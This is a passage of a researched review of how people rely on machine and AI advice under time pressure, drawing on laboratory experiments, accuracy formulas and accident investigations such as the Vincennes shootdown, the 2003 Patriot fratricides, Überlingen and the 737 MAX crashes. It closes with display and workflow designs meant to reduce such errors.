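People also differed widely. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who copied more of the AI's bad suggestions and those who copied fewer. Participants' behavior in the first half of the session predicted their behavior in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard cases under time pressure, the group that copied more scored 55% when it saw the AI's answer first and 70% when it had to answer first. The other group did well on hard cases when it saw the AI's answer first, and was quicker that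 way. The average effect of time pressure may therefore describe few of the people in a particular control room.

Other results from the same paper make the effect look less dependable. Among participants who received a random mixture of the two kinds of help and no help, overreliance was 50% without a timer and 44% with one. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's answer first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56% with a timer, a difference that could be chance. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working quickly without one. Experiments that test the same people with and without a time limit may therefore understate the effect of haste.

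Time pressure can even reduce reliance. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, shortening the first period did not consistently increase reliance, and shortening the second usually reduced it. The reduction is plausible because considering advice takes time, and someone who already has an answer and is about to run out of time can save effort by keeping it.

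Despite these exceptions, some researchers treat the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools while programming. To check the measure, the paper compares 20 people who have one hour to build a web application with 20 who have four. It assumes that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. But programmers with a tight deadline might instead avoid an unfamiliar tool, or use the same tool and skip testing, so a measure that gave both groups the same score could still be valid.

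### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino and colleagues tested military cadets and officers on a task closer to the radar operator's. Thirty-six of them played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack might harm civilians but holding fire might endanger allied troops. In the trials with AI, participants saw a recommendation after reading the scenario and before deciding.

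Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but scenario type is the only factor they report as affecting these percentages.

This doesn't show that time pressure left reliance unchanged. If the AI recommended an attack in about 60% of the dilemmas, people could have started to follow it every time without changing the overall percentage of attack decisions. To measure reliance, the researchers would have to compare each decision with the recommendation before it, especially when the recommendation was wrong.

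Participants also rated how responsible they felt for each decision, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds, and in the dilemmas the shorter limit lowered it from 74 to 70. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it may lead to overreliance. But people could feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had no chance to think about it, whether or not they followed a machine. The differences are also small on a 200-point scale, and how responsible people feel is different from how much they influenced the outcome.

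### When extra reliance helps

Most of these results are consistent once the machine's accuracy is compared with that of the hurried person. Suppose a radar operator and a classifier each judge whether a contact is a threat, and the operator then chooses which answer to use. The choice matters only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. If time pressure makes the operator defer to the classifier more often, accuracy improves only if the classifier is right in more than half of those extra cases.

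If the operator can't tell which disagreements the classifier has got wrong, the pair's accuracy is:

Accuracy of the pair = P + r × (A − P)

Here P is the hurried operator's own accuracy, A is the classifier's accuracy, and r is the share of disagreements in which the operator defers to the classifier. The formula holds because the operator and classifier are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference between A and P comes from their disagreements. Relying more on the classifier raises r, which helps when A is greater than P and hurts when A is smaller.

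The following invented figures show one example of each. In both, haste makes the operator give way in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%.

| | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Hurried operator's own accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Pair, if the operator gives way in 40% of disagreements | 75% | 69% |
| Pair, if the operator gives way in 60% of disagreements | 80% | 66% |

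If the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the operator and the good classifier will disagree on 380 of every 1,000 contacts, and the classifier will be right in 315 of those. Deferring to the classifier in 76 more of these disagreements gains 63 right answers and loses 13, which raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. The operator and the poor classifier will disagree on 450 contacts, and the classifier will be right in only 150. Deferring in 90 more of those gains 30 right answers and loses 60, which lowers accuracy by 3 points.

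To decide whether an operator should overrule a classifier, a designer has to compare the classifier's accuracy with the operator's accuracy under time pressure. An operator who is right 92% of the time with a minute to look should usually overrule a classifier that is right 90% of the time. With three seconds to look, the same operator should probably defer to it.

Relying more on the machine can help a hurried operator without making haste beneficial. Suppose the operator with the good classifier would be right 75% of the time without the rush, and gives way in 40% of disagreements. The unhurried pair would then be right 81% of the time. Haste lowers this to 75% if the operator still gives way at the same rate, and to 80% if the operator gives way more often. The hurried pair would do better than 81% only if the operator gave way in more than 64% of disagreements. Rice's hurried operators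 may have increased their reliance that much, but the participants in the later experiments mostly did not.

The condition also explains why haste helped Rice's operators only when the aid was reliable, and helped more when the targets were hard, since hurried people are bad at finding hard targets on their own. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the aid was right 85% of the time and the hurried group 83.7%, so the group could gain little accuracy by copying it. In the alien task, the AI was right 70% of the time, only slightly more than unaided people without a timer (66%) but far more than those with one (51%). The formula applies only roughly to that task, which had more than two possible answers, but it shows why people could copy more bad suggestions and still lose so little accuracy.

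With numerical estimates, a compromise can be more accurate than either opinion. If the true share of tumour cells is 30%, the expert's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 45%, the halfway point of 32.5% is closer than both, even though the AI was further from the truth than the expert. In the pathology experiment, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 assessments and further away in 234. Giving its advice some extra weight was therefore likely to help on average, but could still do harm in a particular case.

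The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed attacker and a false alarm do very different amounts of harm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the designer should count it ten times when comparing the operator with the classifier. The aid with fewer errors may then be the worse one to follow.

The formula also assumes that the operator defers to the machine blindly. People who can recognise some of the machine's mistakes do better than the formula predicts. In the alien experiment, those who copied fewer bad suggestions scored higher than both the AI alone and people without help, even under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft's results suggest that time pressure may take away this ability, and the pair can then become less accurate even if the operator defers no more often. To distinguish losing this ability from deferring more often, researchers need to report how often people defer when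 the machine is right and how often when it is wrong, counting only the cases where person and machine disagreed. They also need far more than two machine errors per condition, which they could get by using a less accurate aid or running many more trials.

The machine's accuracy should be measured on the kind of case that puts people in a hurry. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on ordinary traffic may do much worse when ten aircraft appear at once, some with damaged equipment and one behaving unlike anything in its training data. The operator's accuracy would fall too, and an average from quiet days can't show which would fall further.

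## What happened in accidents where operators had minutes or seconds?

Accident investigations provide some of the only evidence on how people use machines in a real emergency. The best include recordings of what the machine displayed and testimony about what the crew believed, so a reader can compare the two almost second by second.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks of aircraft with other data, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances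 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor at up to about 385 knots and sending only its civilian identification code. The crew told their captain, William Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter, speeding up and descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the runway, but the area where his equipment read identification codes stayed around the airport instead of moving with the track. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. When a military code appeared, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, he took it to be the airliner's and announced a possible F-14. He had also checked the airline schedule, but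 the flight was 27 minutes late.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The four large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display on a console and say it aloud. These spoken reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data over the ship's internal voice circuit, began to report that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show it above 11,000 feet and still climbing. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Captain Rogers decided to fire.

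Rogers was directing the gun battle, and his own screen was set to show the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring another to bear had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Rogers had left the air picture to a trusted senior officer beside him. That officer could have read the true altitude on his console, but he told investigators that he had acted on reports from people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. The arrangement also left the ship's usual air defence coordinator, who was inexperienced, doing little more than operating a console, so the ship had lost one of the people who would normally have checked the report.

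Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. In that time, one officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14. The rush also affected simple actions, and one operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without success because the coordinator who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons.

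The investigators never fully established why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he was so convinced an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He may also have misread his display, or called out only the range, which was falling, and others mistook it for altitude. Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

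*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match another ship's, and 4474 then went to a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about the airliner using 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The tapes give this some support, since they show 4474 flying at 448 knots, close to the speed two of the crew remembered for the airliner. But they also show 4474 dropping out of the system before the final reports of a descent began. Investigators couldn't recover what Rogers and his senior officers had entered on their consoles, so nobody can check which number they used.

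Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who led the US command for the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who ran the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

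The captain of another US ship, the Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. Cox writes that the captain assumed the Vincennes had better information than he did, and so didn't pass on his assessment. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gunfight.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Vincennes crew got the altitude wrong even though the main system had it right. Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews believed incorrect information from Patriot, an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and guides interceptors to them. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew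 had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The symbol meant only that the aircraft's flight path fitted criteria in the software and that the aircraft hadn't answered an electronic request to identify itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met these criteria. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

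Several safeguards that might have revealed the mistake had already failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code that all the allied aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had little other information to check the symbol against, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

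After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human factors involved, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, but its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and it hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

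This was a fatal case of mode confusion. The director had the authority to start an engagement and did so unintentionally, because he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the rush. A person was in the loop, but he misunderstood the effect of his order, which was the last human action before the launch.

Such errors were also likely because enemy missiles were rare compared with allied flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot and some 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. Patriot shot down two of the allied aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, but those two were among only 11 targets in total. Most alarms for a rare hazard are false for the same reason. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this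 war.

The crews were also out of practice at the work the software had taken over. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". A general described the crews' job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that the Army reduced both the training and the experience of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, which was nearly the opposite of what Bainbridge had recommended for successful automation.

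A similar accident happened in December 2024, during months of Houthi missile attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy jet for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. A second jet narrowly escaped, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, this crew had good reason to expect real missiles, so a shortage of real targets can't fully explain these accidents.

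### The Überlingen collision

At Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance, a person gave an instruction that contradicted the machine's correct one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

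According to the final report of Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the DHL aircraft's TCAS issued one to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew had already begun to descend and the controller repeated his order. The DHL crew followed their TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They collided 36 seconds after the instruction to climb, killing all 71 people on board.

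The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because the system didn't send them to the ground. The DHL crew reported theirs by radio, but he didn't take it in. He was handling two workstations by himself while a colleague rested, an arrangement management had tolerated at night for years, and was also guiding a delayed flight into another airport. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual warning of a conflict was unavailable, and the main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict warning from their equipment and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

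The Tupolev crew had seconds to choose between following the controller and following TCAS, and their instructions didn't clearly establish which took priority. The BFU found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Following the controller was also a natural choice because he normally had the wider view, had spoken first, and sounded certain. But he didn't know what TCAS was instructing the other aircraft to do. The TCAS solution depended on both crews obeying it, so it became much less useful once one crew followed someone else.

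### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to counteract software called MCAS that was responding to false data. Boeing had added MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It moved the horizontal tail for up to about 10 seconds. If a pilot corrected this with the trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds after the correction ended.

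Boeing relied on pilots to handle a malfunction. Its safety assessment assumed that they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and begin to correct it within about four seconds, consistent with guidance that regulators accepted. A US congressional inquiry later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

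In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the same false reading also set off several other warnings. The captain's control column shook continuously, which normally means that the aircraft is about to stall, and messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each warning pointed to a different problem with its own checklist, and none identified the faulty sensor. Another message that would have pointed to the sensor didn't work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional display.

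The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 faced all this shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. According to Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer searched for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel each push. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

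A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening, with a third pilot in the cockpit. MCAS also pushed the nose down several times on that flight, and the pilots corrected it each time. They then switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta. The failure didn't look like the runaway trim they had trained for, in which the tail keeps moving. MCAS stopped and restarted, and it seemed to respond to the pilots' corrections.

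Boeing had told airlines how to respond before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. As with drivers taking over from an automated car, the time needed for a first response didn't reliably indicate the time needed to regain control.

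### Stanislav Petrov and the satellite warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

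The satellites' task was to detect launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, had to report whether the warning was real, and the country's leaders would then decide how to respond. Petrov had only minutes, because missiles from the United States would arrive in less than half an hour. He reported that the warning was a false alarm.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since a handful would invite retaliation without preventing it. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. The specialists watching the satellite images couldn't see any missiles, although the border between day and night made the view poor. Ground radars also detected nothing, which was weak evidence at first because they couldn't see missiles below the horizon, but became stronger as the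 minutes passed.

The number of missiles was probably the strongest evidence available immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The warning would then be 50 times as likely to be false as real, before allowing for how likely an attack was that night. This argument would have been useless if the fault had produced 500 false launches instead of five. Petrov later put his confidence at about 50-50.

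Petrov, like the crew of the Vincennes, judged the signal partly by what he expected an attack to look like, and his expectations made him doubt the machine. Later explanations blamed the false launches on sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which Petrov could not have known at the time. On the Vincennes, Rogers and his officers had intelligence warnings about that weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, so an approaching fighter fitted their expectations and they questioned the signal too little.

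### The strike on a school in Minab

In a much more recent case, whose cause is still disputed, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. It happened during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

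Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the system's help, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people could have worked in parallel, and planners may have chosen some targets long before, so reviewers may have had longer than that to check the school. If the building's entry in a database was years out of date, even a careful reviewer with an hour might have approved it as a target. To tell whether haste, automation bias or bad data caused the error, investigators would have to establish what the system showed about the building, how old that information was, who reviewed it and for how long.

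### Would following the machine have helped?

The table leaves out Minab, because nobody has published what the machine showed there.

| Case | What the machine showed | What people took it to mean | Time available | Would following it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, plus a stray military code | A fighter descending to attack | 3 min 40 s after the captain first heard of it | Yes for the altitude, no for the code |
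| Tornado, 2003 | An incoming anti-radiation missile | The same | About 1 minute | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An incoming ballistic missile | A reason to prepare launchers, without firing yet | Very short, exact figure unclear | No |
| Überlingen, 2002 | An instruction to climb | Advice that ranked below the controller's order | 36 seconds before the collision | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A stall warning and conflicting readings, while software pushed the nose down | Several possible faults | Seconds to counter each push, 11 and 6 minutes in all | No |
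| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | A false alarm | Minutes | No |

Telling operators to trust the machine would have helped the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, who gave an automatic warning too little weight, and would have helped the Vincennes crew judge altitude. It would have done harm in the other cases, including that of the Patriot crew, who gave an automatic warning too much weight. These accidents therefore don't support a general rule to trust machines more or to trust them less, and an organisation that learns only from its last accident may prepare its crews for the wrong kind of accident.

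The cases also differ in whether people had other evidence and could use it in time. On the Vincennes, several consoles showed the true altitude, but nobody in the chain from petty officer to captain looked again. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing else to consult. The MAX pilots had too many signals, and most came from one faulty sensor, so they couldn't independently confirm each other. Petrov could compare the warning with his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which didn't depend on the satellites.

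Another 30 seconds might have saved the Tornado, because the software would probably have corrected itself. On the Vincennes, extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to read the altitude again.

### The limits of accident evidence

Hindsight bias makes the clues that pointed to the right answer stand out from the many that didn't, because investigators already know the outcome. General Crist correctly wrote that a quick look at the console would have shown the airliner climbing, but the officer had dozens of other things to look at and no reason to single that one out. After the F/A-18 shooting, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted.

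Knowing that a decision turned out well can also make the judgment behind it look better than it was. If the United States had launched five missiles in 1983, Petrov's reasoning would have been just as sensible, but historians would remember it as a disastrous mistake. A fairer test would give the same information to experienced operators who don't know the outcome and see how many reach each conclusion.

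Accident files also leave out nearly all the cases that went well. In the month before Iran Air 655, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those challenges are evidence of how crews usually managed, but few people have studied them. We would probably not know about the Lion Air crew who landed safely if the same aircraft hadn't crashed the next day.

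Nobody can work out from accidents alone how often operators should overrule a machine. If operators overruled a system 100 times and were right 95 times, the accident record might contain only the other five, which would make overruling the system look reckless. An organisation would also need to count the successful overrides and the times people followed the machine. Military and aviation organisations could collect some of this data from recordings of routine operations, but the public record of these accidents doesn't contain it.

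Even the facts of a single accident can be incomplete. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the 2003 shootings. Petrov's reasons are known mostly from what he recalled years later. Early official accounts can also repeat the operators' mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. According to a newspaper article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18.

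Investigators also disagree about whether to blame the operator or the designer. When the Vincennes findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that investigators had blamed the sailors. In his report, though, Fogarty found no culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and said that Aegis had worked as designed. A system that works as designed can still make a particular mistake easy, and Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the identification window follow the selected track.

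*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents, though it accepts that human error played a part. The evidence is stronger for Patriot, where the software misclassified the Tornado and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. On the Vincennes, the consoles showed the correct altitude, and the screens explain only why a spoken report mattered so much.

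The explanation of an accident can also depend on who investigates it and what they can change. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points, but listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria and the training as contributory factors.

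The investigators of the Ethiopian Airlines crash never reached full agreement. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, concentrated on MCAS and Boeing. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but complained that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their leaving the engines at take-off power. Both criticisms can be right, because the crew might have been able to turn the trim wheel by hand at a lower speed, but wouldn't have needed to if the software had been better.

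## Which displays and workflows reduce errors when time is short?

A remedy can change how often people follow a machine without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of breaking down the advice of an AI that was right 75% of the time. The breakdowns changed how often participants followed the advice, but when people accepted 10 percentage points more of the correct advice, they also rejected about 9 points less of the wrong advice, almost as if they had simply agreed more often. Agreeing more often, like the extra reliance that haste can cause, helps only when the machine is accurate enough.

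How long a remedy takes also matters. Most experiments on these remedies imposed no deadline, so the time a remedy takes is often the best available clue to how well it would work under time pressure.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If the radar operator has to record a judgement before the classifier's label appears, they have to look at the evidence, and the label can't influence their first impression. But they may then stick to that impression even when the label is right.

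In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image, and others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who made a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its answers first brought only marginal gains, because people also followed its mistakes.

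Other results conflict on whether it helps to judge before seeing the machine's advice. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, time pressure hurt the performance of people who saw the aid's advice first, but not of those who inspected the bag first. In the heart-sound study, judging first did not protect people when the AI failed. In the alien task, hurried people who judged first copied fewer bad suggestions but scored about the same as those who saw the AI's answer immediately.

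If judging first mainly makes people defer less to the machine, that would explain part of the conflict between the results. Deferring less helps only when the person is more accurate than the machine, and the experiments differed on which was more accurate. This can't explain the heart-sound result, where the AI ended up wrong every time, so deferring less should have helped. Those participants seem to have doubted their own answers instead.

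The extra time needed to judge before seeing the AI's advice varies as well. The radiologists took no longer when they judged first, probably because they had to examine the whole X-ray anyway. The hurried participants in the alien-doctor task took 14 seconds longer per patient, because the AI's suggestion would have saved them some of the puzzle-solving. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the order to the person and the case. People who tend to copy bad suggestions would answer first on hard cases, and everyone else would see the advice immediately. They based this on an exploratory analysis and haven't tested a system that switches between the two orders.

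### Merging independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose another workflow, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If the two agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability P, the AI is right with probability A, and their mistakes are unrelated. The accuracy of the final answer is then:

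Accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × P + (1 − P) × A × P

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, or only the AI is right. For example, suppose there are 1,000 contacts, operators are right 80% of the time, and a classifier is right 90% of the time.

| First operator | Classifier | Contacts | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
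| Right | Wrong | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 144 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 928 |

The rule gets 928 contacts right, compared with 900 for the classifier alone, and needs the second operator for 260 of them.

In the ten datasets mentioned earlier, however, people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the rule in the example would classify about 885 contacts correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier alone.

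The rule still did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average, and was ahead in all ten datasets. People who saw advice they disagreed with adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right. On average, people and the AI disagreed in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. Tie-breakers got about 21 of the 34 right, while people deciding whether to take the advice got about 17 or 18. But following the AI every time would also have got 21 right, so a large part of the gain came from giving the AI's answers more weight. When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than people with advice.

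Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing judgements that people had already made separately, so nobody has yet used the rule in these tasks under time pressure. The rule required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital might reserve its most experienced doctors for those cases, which would also improve accuracy, since a strong tie-breaker helped far more than a weak one. A warship with 80 seconds to respond would need both operators to judge every contact at the same time, so the rule would require extra staff rather than extra time.

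With only one operator, software can use odds to combine the operator's answer with the classifier's. Suppose threats and harmless contacts are equally common, and an operator who feels fairly sure is right three times out of four. If that operator answers "threat", the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a threat. If the classifier answers "harmless" and is right nine times out of ten, its answer gives odds of 9 to 1 against. Multiplying the two gives 3 to 1 against. If the operator instead felt certain, and was right 19 times out of 20 at that level of confidence, the combined odds would be about 2 to 1 in favour of a threat. The calculation is instant, but it requires that the operator's mistakes be unrelated to the classifier's, and that there be good records of how often each is right at each level of confidence.

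Splitting a question into parts can also keep people's judgment independent of the AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people got help based on an AI's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. People who answered separate parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers showed no such gap between the two cases.

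### Showing how strong the signal is

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A graded alarm gives some indication, for instance by marking a contact as a "possible" or "likely" threat. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that grading alarms can slightly improve the combined performance of a person and an equally good aid.

When time is short, grading also gives people a way to choose which alarms to check, which they lack when alarms are ungraded. As people get busier, each check takes time from more pressing work, so an alarm needs a higher chance of being true to be worth checking. In the hospital system described earlier, 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the strongest were true. A nurse who needs a 10% chance of a true alert to justify checking should check both kinds, but a busier nurse who needs a 40% chance should check only the strong ones.

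Xu and Sankar (2026) combine a graded output with a limit on false alarms in *Evidence of Absence*. Their system uses sound to detect vehicles that buildings hide from a car's cameras. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate, then set the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate on recordings with no hazard. They also convert the strength of the evidence into a risk between 0 and 1 that matches how often a vehicle was there. On recordings from blind junctions, the system detected as many vehicles as an earlier system did, but with 42% fewer false alarms. Its warnings came on average 1.7 seconds before the vehicle was visible.

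No drivers took part, so the test can't show how drivers would use the warning. At 1.7 seconds, they would have little time to interpret a number. The test car was also standing still, and Xu and Sankar identify noise from a moving car as the main obstacle to using the system on the road.

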